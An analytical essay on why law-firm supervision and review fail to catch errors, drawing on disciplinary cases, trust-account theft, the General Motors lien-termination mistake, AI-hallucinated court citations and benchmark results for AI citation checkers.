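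Kentucky's supreme court publicly reprimanded both senior lawyers. It found that the partner had supervised his colleague only through casual conversation around the office. It also listed what the firm lacked, including deadline reminders, periodic review of files, and cover letters for sending clients copies of court papers. Those letters would also have helped with supervision, since a client who expects copies may notice when they stop coming.

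By contrast, O'Roark describes a South Carolina firm that a court found not to be at fault. Before joining the firm, one of its associates had privately agreed to do accounting and legal work for a business. The business later accused him of malpractice and misappropriating its money, and it sued the firm for negligent supervision, among other things. The firm won without a trial. His employment letter had named the lawyer responsible for his training and work, and the firm's rules required every lawyer to record all professional activities, whether or not they were for the firm's clients. The associate had recorded nothing about the business, the firm had never opened a file for it or billed it, and the business had never dealt with the firm about him.

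O'Roark presents this as a well-supervised firm, and its procedures helped it in court, but they did not uncover the associate's arrangement. The firm learned of it only when he told the firm about the demand letter he had received. He had avoided its records much as Katz avoided her firm's calendar, by leaving things out. The cases differ in that Katz's clients had hired her firm and the South Carolina business had not hired his. Still, a court's finding that supervision was adequate does not show that the supervision would have caught the error.

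### Which practices were missing?

O'Roark looked for recurring problems on the website of the National Organization of Bar Counsel and in several other sources. Some firms had no systems for accepting clients, tracking deadlines or reviewing files, and some relied on informal contact instead. Others delegated too much to unlicensed staff without watching them more closely, or failed to monitor clients' money. He also blamed excessive targets for billable hours and too many inexperienced lawyers for each senior one.

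Maryland's other cases fit this list well. Ficker, a lawyer the state repeatedly disciplined, gave too many cases to too few lawyers, mostly at the last minute. Another, Mooney, left an associate unprepared because she received a case only the day before trial. Thomas Pertler, the chief prosecutor of a Minnesota county, repeatedly failed to tell defendants that a police witness had a record of serious misconduct, which the law required him to disclose. An assistant had given him a draft policy on such disclosures, but he never adopted it. He consented to disbarment, mainly for his own intentional failures, but Minnesota Lawyer reports that the findings also included breaches of Rule 5.1 for having no policy and for not training his assistants.

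Firms without disciplinary records may not do all these things either. O'Roark asked several experienced lawyers with excellent reputations how their firms complied with the supervision rules, and the question perplexed them. They dealt with problems as they arose, and none mentioned supervising the accounts that hold clients' money. If this is typical, as O'Roark guesses, many firms lack the same practices and never get into trouble, so the disciplinary cases can't show how much difference the practices make.

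The cases are better evidence of how a particular error stayed hidden. In most of them, the supervisor learned about the work mainly from the person doing it. Katz chose which of her files were reviewed and reported on her own progress, and Naros found out what had gone to court only if her paralegal told her. Minnesota Lawyer recommends that a partner or an outside lawyer review representative samples of files at set intervals and interview selected lawyers and staff. Under that system, Katz could not have chosen which of her files the reviewer saw.

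### Theft by trusted staff

Katz hid her mistakes because she was afraid of losing her job. Other subordinates deceive their supervisors for money, and they have plenty of opportunity because law firms often hold money that belongs to clients, such as settlement payments. A firm must keep this money apart from its own. It usually pools many clients' money in a single trust account, and an employee keeps the books.

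The bookkeeper in the New York Court of Appeals' *Matter of Galasso* (2012) was Anthony Galasso, whose brother Peter was a partner in the firm. Anthony had started there as a file clerk and messenger. In June 2004 Peter agreed to hold about $4.8 million for a divorcing couple, Steven and Wendy Baron, until a court decided what should happen to it. Anthony deposited the money in a new account, having apparently altered the application to allow electronic transfers and make him a signatory. By January 2007 he had moved about $4.5 million out in roughly 90 internet transfers, seemingly to replace money he had already taken from other accounts. The bank's real statements went to a post office box, and Anthony gave the partners false ones. He also stole from the firm's pooled account by forging the partners' signatures on cheques.

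Anthony confessed and went to prison. The local prosecutor's office concluded that nothing in the documents he had given the firm would have raised suspicion. The court accepted that the fraud was relatively sophisticated, but it still faulted Peter because he had received warnings. Steven Baron's accountant had noticed a discrepancy of nearly $5,000, and Peter had let Anthony sort it out with the bank. On another occasion, Peter asked for a $100,000 cheque from the Barons' account. Anthony brought him one drawn on the pooled account, and Peter signed it. When Kimmel & Silverman learned of the first dismissal, they made a similar mistake by relying on Katz to explain it.

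Peter Galasso's suspension lasted two years. The New York Appellate Division, Second Department, suspended his partner James Langione for six months in *Matter of Langione* (2015). Neither partner had read the pooled account's bank statements, and both relied on monthly reports that Anthony wrote.

A firm can expose this kind of theft by reconciling the account, which means comparing the bank's statement with the firm's own record of deposits and payments and with a list of how much belongs to each client. The totals should agree. In one of the charges against Langione, the firm deposited $100,000 for a client named Sandra Crawford on 1 March 2004. By 17 March it had paid itself $52,220.29 from that deposit, which left $47,779.71. On 8 April the entire account held $2,695.88, so at least $45,083.83 was missing, and more if the account was supposed to hold anyone else's money that day. The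 person doing this subtraction need not be a better bookkeeper than Anthony or know how he took the money.

But the bank statement has to come directly from the bank. Anthony's false statements could easily have matched his false books, and a partner who carefully reconciled the two would then have found nothing wrong. The firm's accountant reviewed documents that Anthony produced and also missed the theft. Langione testified that he routinely checked with the bank that deposits had cleared. The judges doubted this, partly because money was still going into an account he believed the firm had closed. Even if he did make those calls, he was confirming only that the money had arrived, not that it stayed there.

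In simpler cases, less would have been enough. In the case where the court warned against "overkill", a secretary in the District of Columbia stole more than $50,000 from the estates of incapacitated people whom her employer served as guardian. As O'Roark quotes the decision, the lawyer needed only to keep the chequebooks secure and review the monthly bank statements periodically. Steven Rosso, a Minnesota lawyer whose long-serving office manager stole client and firm money, did not review the activity in his trust accounts or any reports on them. The Minnesota Supreme Court suspended him for at least 12 months, though his admitted violations also included taking an improper loan from a client.

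A long period without known problems is good evidence of an employee's honesty only if someone was looking for problems during that time. Rosso's office manager and Naros's paralegal had worked for their employers for years, and Anthony Galasso was family. It is natural to trust such people more than a new employee, and Maryland's court suggested that supervision can relax once an employee has shown that she is reliable. In an earlier case, the court had disciplined a lawyer named Zuckerman for letting a paralegal write trust-account cheques within two or three days of hiring her. Anthony Galasso, however, had apparently been stealing before the Barons' money arrived, and his brother would have seen those months as more good service.

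### Making firms assess themselves

Each of these cases concerns one firm's failures, but the Australian state of New South Wales tried requiring better systems across many firms at once. From 2001 it allowed law firms to become ordinary companies with outside shareholders. In return, each incorporated firm had to make one of its lawyers, the "legal practitioner director", responsible for "appropriate management systems", which the statute did not define. Fortney and Gordon (2012), in *Adopting Law Firm Management Systems to Survive and Thrive*, describe how the state's legal services commissioner, Steve Mark, worked out a definition with lawyers, insurers and educators. They settled on ten areas, based largely on client complaints. One was supervision of staff, and others included delay, communication, conflicts of interest and trust accounts.

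When a firm incorporates, the commissioner's office sends the director a form on which to rate the firm in each area. The form gives examples of suitable procedures but does not prescribe any. If the director reports that the firm is compliant, the office normally takes no further action. If not, the office sends advice and follows up. It can also audit firms, which gives directors some reason to be honest.

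Parker, Gordon and Mark (2010), in *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management*, tested whether this reduced complaints, using the forms of 620 incorporated firms. On their first attempt, 62% of the firms rated themselves compliant in all ten areas, and about half of the rest became compliant within three months. Firms gave themselves some of their lowest ratings for supervision and client communication, and their highest for trust accounts.

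The researchers found that after firms completed their first self-assessment, their rate of complaints to the regulator fell by two thirds. This was about a third of the rate for firms that had not incorporated. But the researchers found little evidence that firms with higher self-ratings received fewer complaints. They concluded that firms benefited from what they learned and changed while filling in the form, and that the level of compliance they claimed made no difference.

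A fall of two thirds is very large for such a light requirement, so other explanations deserve consideration. The study's figures count against one of them, that better-run firms were more likely to incorporate. If the incorporated firms' rate fell to a third of its earlier level and was then a third of other firms' rate, the two groups must have started at about the same level. The researchers also reported that neither incorporation itself nor differences between the two kinds of firm could account for the drop. But every incorporated firm had to do the assessment, so there was no comparable group of incorporated firms that never did it, and firms were not randomly assigned to incorporate.

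It is harder to rule out that firms became more careful because the office that handles complaints had written to them and mentioned its power to audit. In that case, the letter might have worked just as well without the ten areas. Firms may also have become better at keeping clients happy, for example by returning calls promptly, without making fewer legal errors. The form concentrated on common causes of complaints, and the researchers acknowledged that complaint rates are less informative about matters that concern clients less, such as duties to the court.

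The finding about ratings is ambiguous too. An earlier study by Seamus Miller and Matthew Ward, which Fortney and Gordon summarise, examined records of 200 incorporated firms and found that those reporting high compliance did receive relatively few complaints. Parker and colleagues had a much larger sample, so their result is probably more reliable. But it may only mean that directors rated their firms inaccurately. A careful director might notice faults in a good system and give it a low rating, while a careless one might give full marks without checking. Kimmel & Silverman could have truthfully reported having a computerised system for tracking deadlines.

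Two of the three researchers, Mark and Gordon, worked for the regulator whose programme they evaluated, and Mark ran it. Parker's university funded her part with a small grant, and the regulator did not pay her. Mark and Gordon's employment is no reason to dismiss the result, but a replication by people with no stake in the programme would be valuable.

In 2012 Susan Fortney, an American law professor, surveyed directors of firms with at least two solicitors. She worked with the regulator but took no pay from it. Of the 356 directors she invited, 141 completed the questionnaire. Asked about their first self-assessment, 84% said that their firms had reviewed their policies or procedures, 71% that they had revised them and 47% that they had adopted new ones. Only 29% said that they had paid more attention to ethics initiatives. Two thirds spent less than a tenth of their working time on ethics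 matters.

These answers make it more plausible that the form changed how firms operated, but they have weaknesses. About 60% of the directors did not complete the survey, and the commissioner himself had written to firms to introduce it, although responses were anonymous. The directors were also describing their own diligence. Fortney did not ask them to count errors before and after, and few firms could have done so.

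The Wyoming Bar Journal's *Office of Bar Counsel* (2018) reported that efforts to introduce the approach were under way in Colorado, Illinois and several Canadian provinces. Based on the evidence from New South Wales, it probably reduces complaints, but whether it makes supervisors better at catching errors in the work itself is much less certain.

### Random audits and overdraft notices

New Jersey's Office of Attorney Ethics sends auditors to randomly chosen law firms, whether or not anyone has complained, rather than relying on firms to describe their own systems. It also receives reports when a lawyer's trust account is overdrawn. New Jersey Courts (2025) announced the publication of the 2024 figures in September 2025. The table compares them with the 2023 figures.

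| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits of law firms | 769 | 744 |
| Lawyers disciplined through random audits | 12 | 16 |
| Trust account overdrafts reported | 143 | 184 |
| Lawyers disciplined through overdraft reports | 8 | 14 |

In 2024, the New Jersey Office of Attorney Ethics disciplined about one lawyer for every 47 random audits and about one for every 13 overdraft reports. The 2023 figures show a similar difference. These ratios are rough, because disciplinary cases can take a long time and some of the lawyers were probably identified in earlier years. An overdraft is a sign that something may be wrong, so it isn't surprising that a larger share of the reports lead to discipline. Three of the lawyers exposed by random audits lost their licences in 2024, as did three in 2023.

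Random audits are also valuable because, unlike complaints, they can reach firms whose clients suspect nothing. But the number of lawyers disciplined is a poor estimate of how many firms mishandle money, because it leaves out faults too small for discipline. It also doesn't separate lawyers who stole from those who failed to notice an employee stealing, and it can't show how many people didn't steal because an auditor might come.

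An overdraft report costs the regulator very little, but a thief can avoid triggering one by keeping the balance above zero. When at least $45,000 of Sandra Crawford's money was missing, the account still held $2,695.88, enough for a small cheque to clear. Anthony Galasso also moved money between accounts to cover what he had taken. An auditor who compared the balance with what the firm owed its clients would have found the shortage that day, whereas an overdraft report would have come only once Galasso failed to refill the account in time.

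## Why do several reviewers in a row miss the same error?

Kimmel and Galasso relied mostly on what their subordinates told them. Other errors get through even though several people review the same document, which ought to be unlikely. Suppose that three reviewers each miss 30% of errors and that their checks are independent, meaning that one reviewer's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on whether the others missed it. Then only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of errors get past all three.

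Reviewers may relax because they know that others will look. If a careful reviewer working alone catches 70% of errors, three equally careful reviewers in a row would miss only 2.7%. But if each of the three relaxes and catches only 40%, together they miss 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 21.6%, which is eight times as many. The careful reviewer alone would miss 30%, so the two extra people add little. If each of the three catches less than about a third, together they miss more errors than the careful reviewer does alone.

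Careful reviewers can also all miss the same errors. Suppose one error in five is of a kind that nobody looks for. All of those get through, along with 2.7% of the rest, so the three careful reviewers miss about 22% in total. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal this. A reviewer who catches 70% of all errors might be catching 87.5% of the errors he looks for and none of the others. Three such reviewers would together miss just over 20%.

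These percentages are made up, but lawyers have run into both problems.

### The wrong loan on the list

In 2001 General Motors raised up to about $300 million through a "synthetic lease", in effect a loan arranged as a lease, secured by 12 pieces of real estate. In 2006 it borrowed about $1.5 billion from a different group of lenders, secured by assets that included the equipment and fixtures at 42 of its facilities. JPMorgan acted as agent for both groups, but the deals were otherwise unrelated.

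American lenders give public notice of this kind of security by filing a short form called a financing statement. Another form, a termination statement, cancels the notice. It identifies the original filing by number, so a reader can't easily tell which loan it affects.

*In re Motors Liquidation Company*, a 2013 decision of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York, gives the fullest account of what happened next. In September 2008 General Motors told its law firm, Mayer Brown, that it was about to pay off the roughly $150 million it still owed on the lease. A partner gave the job to an associate, who asked a paralegal to find the financing statements. The paralegal did not know which deal the associate was working on or why he wanted the search. From an earlier search on General Motors, the paralegal identified three filings in Delaware. Two were for the lease, but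 the third was the main filing for the $1.5 billion loan. The associate put all three on a checklist of closing documents, and another paralegal drafted forms to terminate them.

On 15 October the associate emailed nearly 100 pages of drafts, including ten termination forms, to Simpson Thacher, JPMorgan's counsel on the lease. He did not attach the original filings. A Simpson Thacher lawyer replied "Nice job on the documents" and had one comment, about a phrase describing JPMorgan's role, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2015). The same lawyer later approved instructions to the company handling the closing, which repeated the three file numbers. The JPMorgan managing director who supervised the payoff also received the drafts and raised no concerns, although he had signed the $1.5 billion loan for the bank. General Motors, which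 also received the checklist, repaid the lease on 30 October, and Mayer Brown had the forms filed.

The checklist contained two clues. It dated the third filing 30 November 2006, five years after the lease began and one day after the $1.5 billion loan agreement. It also described the filing as covering equipment and fixtures at "certain U.S. manufacturing facilities", but the lease mostly covered warehouses, parking decks and other real estate. Neither clue was conclusive, since one of the lease properties was an engine plant. But a reviewer who opened the original filing and compared it with the lease would probably have seen the mistake quickly, without unusual expertise.

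Nobody seems to have made that comparison. The bankruptcy court found that the lawyers and their clients on both sides knew which file numbers were on the forms, but didn't know that one of the numbers belonged to the other loan. They all believed they were working on the lease. The Simpson Thacher lawyer's one comment suggests that the lawyer checked whether the documents were complete and correctly worded, and by that standard they were nearly perfect.

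Sending the same package to more people might not have helped. The checklist, the termination form and the closing instructions all repeated the number from the paralegal's search, so a reviewer who carefully compared them would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, a partner at Galasso's firm could have reconciled false books with false bank statements.

The reviewers also had little reason to worry about this error. General Motors wanted its lenders to release everything they held under the lease, so its lawyers had more reason to look for a missing release than for an extra one. Simpson Thacher had to protect lenders from releasing too much, but JPMorgan had used other law firms for the $1.5 billion loan. One of them, Morgan Lewis, discovered the mistake about two weeks after General Motors filed for bankruptcy in June 2009. It was presumably checking whether the $1.5 billion loan was still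 secured, which nobody working on the lease had thought to do.

The bankruptcy court held that the termination had no effect because neither side had intended it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed after Delaware's supreme court advised that a lender who authorises a filing is bound by it, even if the lender does not understand its effect. The Delaware judges added that a lender "ought to review the statement carefully" first. By then General Motors had repaid the loan in full during its bankruptcy, and its unsecured creditors wanted the money back. *Long fight over error in JPMorgan loan to GM settles* (Hals, 2019) reports that the lenders and investors agreed to pay $231 million to end the dispute.

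Some of the lenders also sued Mayer Brown. In *Oakland Police & Fire Retirement System v. Mayer Brown, LLP*, Hamilton (2017) ruled for the federal appeals court in Chicago that the firm owed them no duty. Someone has to write the first draft of every document in a deal, and doing so does not make a lawyer responsible to the other side. JPMorgan had its own lawyers, and they had "no valid justification for relying on Mayer Brown's drafts". Simpson Thacher could therefore treat the drafts as competent work, but not as work already checked for JPMorgan's benefit.

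The lenders' complaint alleges that the second paralegal noticed the wrong loan while preparing the termination forms and told the associate, who ignored the warning. Hamilton accepted this allegation only to decide whether the case could go ahead. The allegation conflicts with the bankruptcy court's finding that everyone who testified, including the associate and both paralegals, first learned of the mistake in June 2009. If the allegation were true, one of the checks would have caught the error, and the failure would have been the associate's response.

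### Four names on each motion

The reviewers of the General Motors documents seem to have read them without asking the right question. At Butler Snow, a large American law firm, three lawyers handled the same motions and each left the new citations for somebody else to check, according to the sanctions order in *Johnson v. Dunn* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, 2025).

The law firm Butler Snow was defending the former head of Alabama's prison system in a lawsuit brought by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. In May 2025 the firm filed two discovery motions that together contained five hallucinated citations. William Cranford had drafted both and sent them to his supervisors, William Lunsford, who led the practice group, and Matthew Reeves, Lunsford's deputy.

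Reeves wanted authorities for two fairly ordinary legal points, so he asked ChatGPT for cases and added them to the drafts without looking any of them up. Cranford checked the revisions for grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed the motions. He told the court that he did not typically check citations that came from Reeves or Lunsford.

Lunsford did not read the first motion because he was busy with other work. He received the revised draft of the second on a Sunday evening, scanned the facts and headings, and replied within about fifteen minutes that he had no changes. He explained that Reeves had already reviewed the draft and that he himself would have looked more closely "if I was the sole reviewing attorney". Reviewers rarely admit so plainly that someone else's review made them less careful. In this case, that review also introduced the error, because Reeves reviewed most of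 the draft but wrote the new citations himself, and nobody reviewed those.

This division of work made some sense because the group's cases raised much the same legal questions, and Reeves and Lunsford usually took authorities from earlier briefs. Everyone expected the person who added an authority to make sure it was accurate. Lunsford said that in more than ten years he had never known Reeves to add a citation without validating it. The judge, Anna Manasco, pointed out that Lunsford had described no procedure that would have shown him if Reeves had. Still, an outside firm later checked more than 2,400 citations in the lawyers' other filings and found no fabricated ones, so the arrangement may have worked fairly well while the citations came from old briefs. It failed when Reeves started using a much less reliable source and his colleagues could not tell from the drafts that he had.

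Reviewers also had no reason to doubt the legal points, because real cases turned out to support them, which Manasco called "a stroke of pure luck". An experienced lawyer reading the motions for sense would have agreed with the points and might well have moved on.

Each motion listed four lawyers. The fourth on the first motion was Daniel Chism, an associate who had received copies of the emails but had not reviewed the draft. The fourth on the second was Lynette Potter, who knew nothing about the motion and whose name Cranford had included by mistake. None of the listed lawyers had checked the new citations, although four names could suggest that four lawyers had reviewed each motion. Johnson's lawyers challenged the citations three days after the second filing. Manasco wrote that even a spot check by Cranford would have quickly revealed the problem.

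She publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the Alabama State Bar and any other authorities that license them. She also required them to give her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case, and to every lawyer at Butler Snow. She released Chism, Potter and the firm without sanction.

The firm escaped largely because it had tried to prevent this. In June 2023 it had warned all its lawyers that AI output could look well researched and still be entirely wrong. Its policy required lawyers to get written permission from a practice group leader before using AI for research, and to check the results fully by traditional methods. Reeves admitted that he knew of the restrictions and had not followed them.

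The type of motion probably helped the firm as well. Rule 11 does not cover discovery motions, so Manasco had to use the court's inherent powers. Those require bad faith or its equivalent, and she found no evidence of that in the firm's own conduct. Under Rule 11, the firm would ordinarily have shared responsibility for what its lawyers did. Her decision to release the firm is therefore weak evidence that its checks were adequate.

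The permission rule worked only if lawyers asked for permission. Lunsford would have had to approve any request from his group and had never received one, but he couldn't infer from this that no one was using ChatGPT. After the case began, the firm promised a procedure to confirm, before filing, that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. It also acknowledged that it needed to tell junior lawyers clearly that they must verify whatever they sign, even when a senior lawyer sent it.

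### A firm that already had a citation review

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known American law firms, already had rules for reviewing citations when it filed a motion containing AI hallucinations in a New York bankruptcy case. Andrew Dietderich, co-head of its restructuring group, apologised to the judge in a letter on 18 April 2026. According to the news report *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*, the firm required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI and tracked whether they had. Dietderich wrote that whoever prepared the motion had not followed the AI policy, and that the firm's citation review had missed the errors. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them.

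The quoted parts of the letter don't describe what the reviewers did, so it is hard to tell whether they relied on one another, checked only some citations or looked for the wrong things. But the review also missed other mistakes, which the firm attributed at least partly to manual error. If the reviewers had looked up every citation, they should have caught many errors of both kinds. So the problem probably went beyond unfamiliarity with AI.

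The training records couldn't have revealed it either. They showed that a lawyer had finished the course, but not whether anyone had opened the cases cited in a particular motion.

Outsiders found the errors in all three cases, as they did with most errors on record, and they had their own reasons for looking. Morgan Lewis represented JPMorgan on the loan that had lost its security, and Johnson's lawyers and Boies Schiller represented opposing parties.

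### Lawyers who sign what others wrote

Many American courts let a lawyer from another state appear in a single case only if a locally licensed lawyer, called local counsel, also takes part. The visiting lawyer often knows the case better and does most of the drafting, and local counsel signs or files the document. Each can easily assume that the other has checked it.

Manasco's order cites *Versant Funding v. Teras*, a 2025 Florida case in which the visiting lawyer drafted a response with AI. Local counsel took no part in the drafting but filed the response without making sure that the citation was accurate. The court sanctioned both lawyers, with penalties of $500 to $1,000. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case from the same year, some of the lawyers had let a colleague sign for them and never received the motions before filing. The court still penalised them, because a lawyer cannot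 delegate the duty to ensure that existing law supports a filing. Penalties in that case ranged from $1,000 to $3,000.

Both courts were right to reject the excuse that someone else wrote the document. If a signature meant only that the signer trusted a colleague, a second signature would give a judge no more reason to believe the document. But making every signer fully responsible doesn't necessarily stop signers from relying on each other. A local lawyer who knows that the visiting lawyer faces the same penalty may feel safer skipping the check, particularly if the penalty is small. Manasco doubted that modest fines deter much, since there were already so many cases to cite.

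### Making the checks independent

Adding another reviewer helps little unless the new reviewer is likely to catch what the others miss. The three careful reviewers who never look for one error in five miss about 22% of errors in total. A fourth person who reviews in the same way would reduce that only to 20.6%. If the fourth person instead looks only for the neglected kind of error and catches 70% of those, the total falls to 8.2%. A fourth AI system checking the work of three others would likewise add little if all four tended to overlook the same errors.

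Reviewers are more likely to catch different errors if they have different questions to answer. In the General Motors deal, one Simpson Thacher lawyer could have reviewed the wording while a colleague wrote down, for each of the ten termination forms, which loan the original filing secured. A general request for comments, like the one sent with the drafts, leaves each recipient to decide what to look for, and lawyers with similar training may well choose the same things.

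Reviewers also need different sources. The person identifying the loans should have started from the original filings and the lease agreement, because an error in the checklist would carry over into anything checked against it. Likewise, someone checking Reeves's citations should have looked them up in a legal database. Asking ChatGPT whether the cases were real would have been little use, since in *Mata* it had supplied the text of nonexistent decisions.

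Finally, a specific person has to be responsible for each check. Lunsford was the principal lawyer for all the firm's work for Alabama's prison system, but this broad responsibility did not lead him to look up a single case. His group understood that whoever added a citation should verify it. It would have been safer to give that job to someone else, and to require a fresh check whenever anyone added a citation to a draft. A short note saying that Reeves had added five citations and nobody had looked them up would have been more useful to Lunsford than knowing that Reeves had "reviewed" the motion.

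Making one person responsible for catching a kind of error may encourage everyone else to stop looking for it, but it can still reduce the number of errors missed. A single checker who catches 95% of bad citations misses 5%, while three people who each check less carefully miss 21.6%. But the checker has to understand the purpose of the check. Mayer Brown gave one paralegal the job of finding the right filings, but the paralegal could not recognise a wrong one without knowing which loan General Motors was paying off.

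## Which errors do mechanical checks catch?

A mechanical check requires an outside record and some patience but very little judgement. Examples include comparing a termination form with the original filing, or a citation with a legal database. These checks suit a supervisor whose subordinate knows more than she does, because she can discover that a case doesn't exist without understanding the argument it was meant to support.

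### Checking a citation

An American case citation contains several facts that have to agree. Liu and colleagues give the example *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of a series of law reports called F.2d, and the relevant passage is on page 767. A federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, decided the case in 1993. Someone checking the citation can go through five steps:

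1. Look up the volume and first page to see whether a case begins there.
2. Compare that case's name with the name in the brief.
3. Search the decision for any words the brief quotes.
4. See whether the passage is on the page cited.
5. Read enough of the decision to tell whether it supports the brief's claim.

Searching only for a case's name can miss a hallucinated citation. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a name search would have turned up a real case for three of the five hallucinated citations. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, the real *United States v. Baker* concerns a criminal sentence, and the page cited belongs to a different case. The only *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* anyone could find was a 1939 appeal over a traffic offence. A case called *Williams v. Asplundh Tree Expert Co.* also exists, but it doesn't support the point in the motion.

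A careful person without legal training could look up a case, compare the names and find a quotation on its page. But to decide whether the case supports the claim, the checker has to understand both. Even an exact quotation can mislead if the judge was describing the losing side's argument. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tests AI models on 3,396 claims about court decisions, which a decision may support, refute or not contain. Some claims add a plausible detail, such as the length of a prison sentence, that appears nowhere in the decision. No passage contradicts such a claim, so the checker may have to read the whole decision to be sure. Experts can also disagree at this step. When a second expert reviewed 40 of the false claims that Liu and colleagues wrote for their own test, the reviewers agreed on 95% of them and considered the rest borderline.

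### AI as the checker

That test, called LePhantomCite, measures how much of this work AI systems can do. It contains 1,300 short texts. Of these, 1,000 are excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common. The researchers inserted errors into half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are AI-written statements of what a court decided, most of them wrong. The AI systems had to identify the false passages in at most 30 steps per text. They could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

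The table shows recall, the share of errors each system found, on the 390 texts the researchers kept for testing. GPT-5 is an OpenAI model from August 2025, and Claude Code is an Anthropic agent, which here ran the newer model Opus 4.8.

| Error | What the checker needs | GPT-5 | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | List of cases | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name belongs to another case | List of cases | 100% | 83.8% |
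| Quotation is inexact | Text of the decision | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Page is wrong | Text with page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Case does not support the claim | Text and judgement | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had earlier reported somewhat different results for GPT-5 in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* GPT-5 caught 100% of nonexistent cases, 97.1% of mismatched names, 82.6% of misquotations and 84.0% of misrepresentations, but only 18.2% of wrong page references.

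In both sets of results, GPT-5 was much better at judging what a case stood for than at confirming a page number, which anyone with the printed volume could do. This is because page numbers often come from commercial publishers, and free databases may not include them. Of the decisions the AI systems retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. The researchers also made each wrong reference point to another page of the same decision, so the system could not detect the error without an edition that marks the pages.

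The results may somewhat overstate how well mechanical checks catch misrepresentations. More than half of the misrepresentations in the full set seem to come from the 300 AI-written statements, and a plainly wrong summary of a case is probably easier to catch than a slight overstatement in a well-written brief.

A system could find every error by flagging everything, so false alarms matter too. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were real errors. Claude Code found fewer of the errors, 62.8%, but 76.1% of its flags were correct. False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary briefs, which contain far fewer errors than these excerpts. If there were ten times as much correct material for every error, and GPT-5 flagged correct material at the same rate, only about 6% of its flags would be correct. A lawyer who had to investigate every flag might soon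 start ignoring them.

### When the record is incomplete or wrong

Some of the false alarms arose because a real case was missing from CourtListener. CourtListener lacked about a tenth of the citations in the original briefs, mostly ones that use the numbering of the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis. The test included 132 such missing citations, all correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, flagged 65.9% of them as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code 10.9%. The better systems looked for other evidence, such as a later court decision that cited the same case.

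This also makes the perfect score for nonexistent cases less impressive. The researchers invented those citations using names of law reports that don't exist, and real hallucinations are often more plausible. Four of the five in *Johnson v. Dunn* had Westlaw numbers, so a checker with only the free database could not easily have distinguished them from real cases missing from that database. Someone with a Westlaw subscription could have looked up the number given for *Wilson v. Jackson* and found that it belonged to a maritime injury case.

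Commercial databases make mistakes too. After the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's invented decisions to his order, Westlaw and Lexis both added its full text, with links to the cases it cited, according to the UNC Law Library. They removed the text within a few days. Both have also occasionally linked a fake citation to the real case at the same reference, which could reassure a reader who saw the link but didn't open it.

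Lawyers don't always complete these checks, even with a good database. GPT-5 found more than ten typing errors in the original briefs that the lawyers who filed them had missed, including a citation to volume 216 that should have been to volume 276. AI systems can also leave the checks unfinished. GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the test texts, although half of all the excerpts contained no more than two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected had over 1,000 citations.

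With newer models, it may become less necessary to check that a cited source exists. *NitiBench+* (2026) asked AI models questions about Thai law and checked whether the statute sections they cited from memory existed. Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. A smaller model, GLM 5.3 Flash, still invented 14.9%. These results concern Thai statutes, not American cases, and a section that exists can still be the wrong one. If the best models stop inventing sources, finding most of the remaining errors will require reading the source.

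### Checking 2,400 citations

After the hallucinations in *Johnson v. Dunn* came to light, Butler Snow reviewed 52 federal court dockets involving the lawyers concerned and checked every citation in the 40 that had any. It found no more apparent hallucinations. It then paid Morgan Lewis, the firm that had discovered the General Motors mistake, to check the same 40 dockets again. Twenty-eight Morgan Lewis lawyers checked at least 2,400 citations across 330 filings. They found no more fabricated citations and no real sources that were unrelated to the points they were cited for.

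The court's order does not give the hours or the cost. At a guess of ten minutes per citation, the work would have taken 400 hours. It found nothing, but that result helped Butler Snow, because Judge Manasco cited it when she decided not to suspend the lawyers from practising in her court.

The same work would have been much less of a burden if done before each filing. The audit covered about seven citations per filing, which would take a little over an hour to check at the same guessed speed. The burden came from having to recheck two years of filings because nobody could show that anyone had checked them the first time.

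### Deadline calendars

Law firms have long used mechanical checks for deadlines. According to LAWPRO's *Common practice pitfalls* (2026), a lawyer may miss a deadline because she never found out what it was, didn't put it in the calendar, or didn't act when it came up.

Double entry mainly catches mistakes in the calendar. A paralegal reads a court order, works out the deadline and enters it. A second person works out the deadline from the original order and compares it with the entry. ISBA Mutual's *Calendaring Slip* (2018), a sample form from a malpractice insurer, has a separate line for verifying the data entry. ALPS Insurance's *The False Sense of Security that Comes with Redundant Calendaring Systems* recommends giving the second person the original documents, so the paralegal's mistakes don't carry over. It also warns lawyers to keep checking even after eighteen months without an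 error.

Cruff, in *Do right by your Docket*, instead recommends a calendar that requires only a single entry for each date. This prevents some mistakes. LawToolBox (2025), which sells calendar software, gives the example of a trial date that determines 25 other deadlines in four lawyers' calendars. If the court moves the trial, someone working by hand has to delete and retype 100 entries. Software can move them all at once, but if someone types the wrong trial date, all four calendars will show the same 25 wrong deadlines. It is probably best to let the software copy the dates and have a second person check the date the others depend on.

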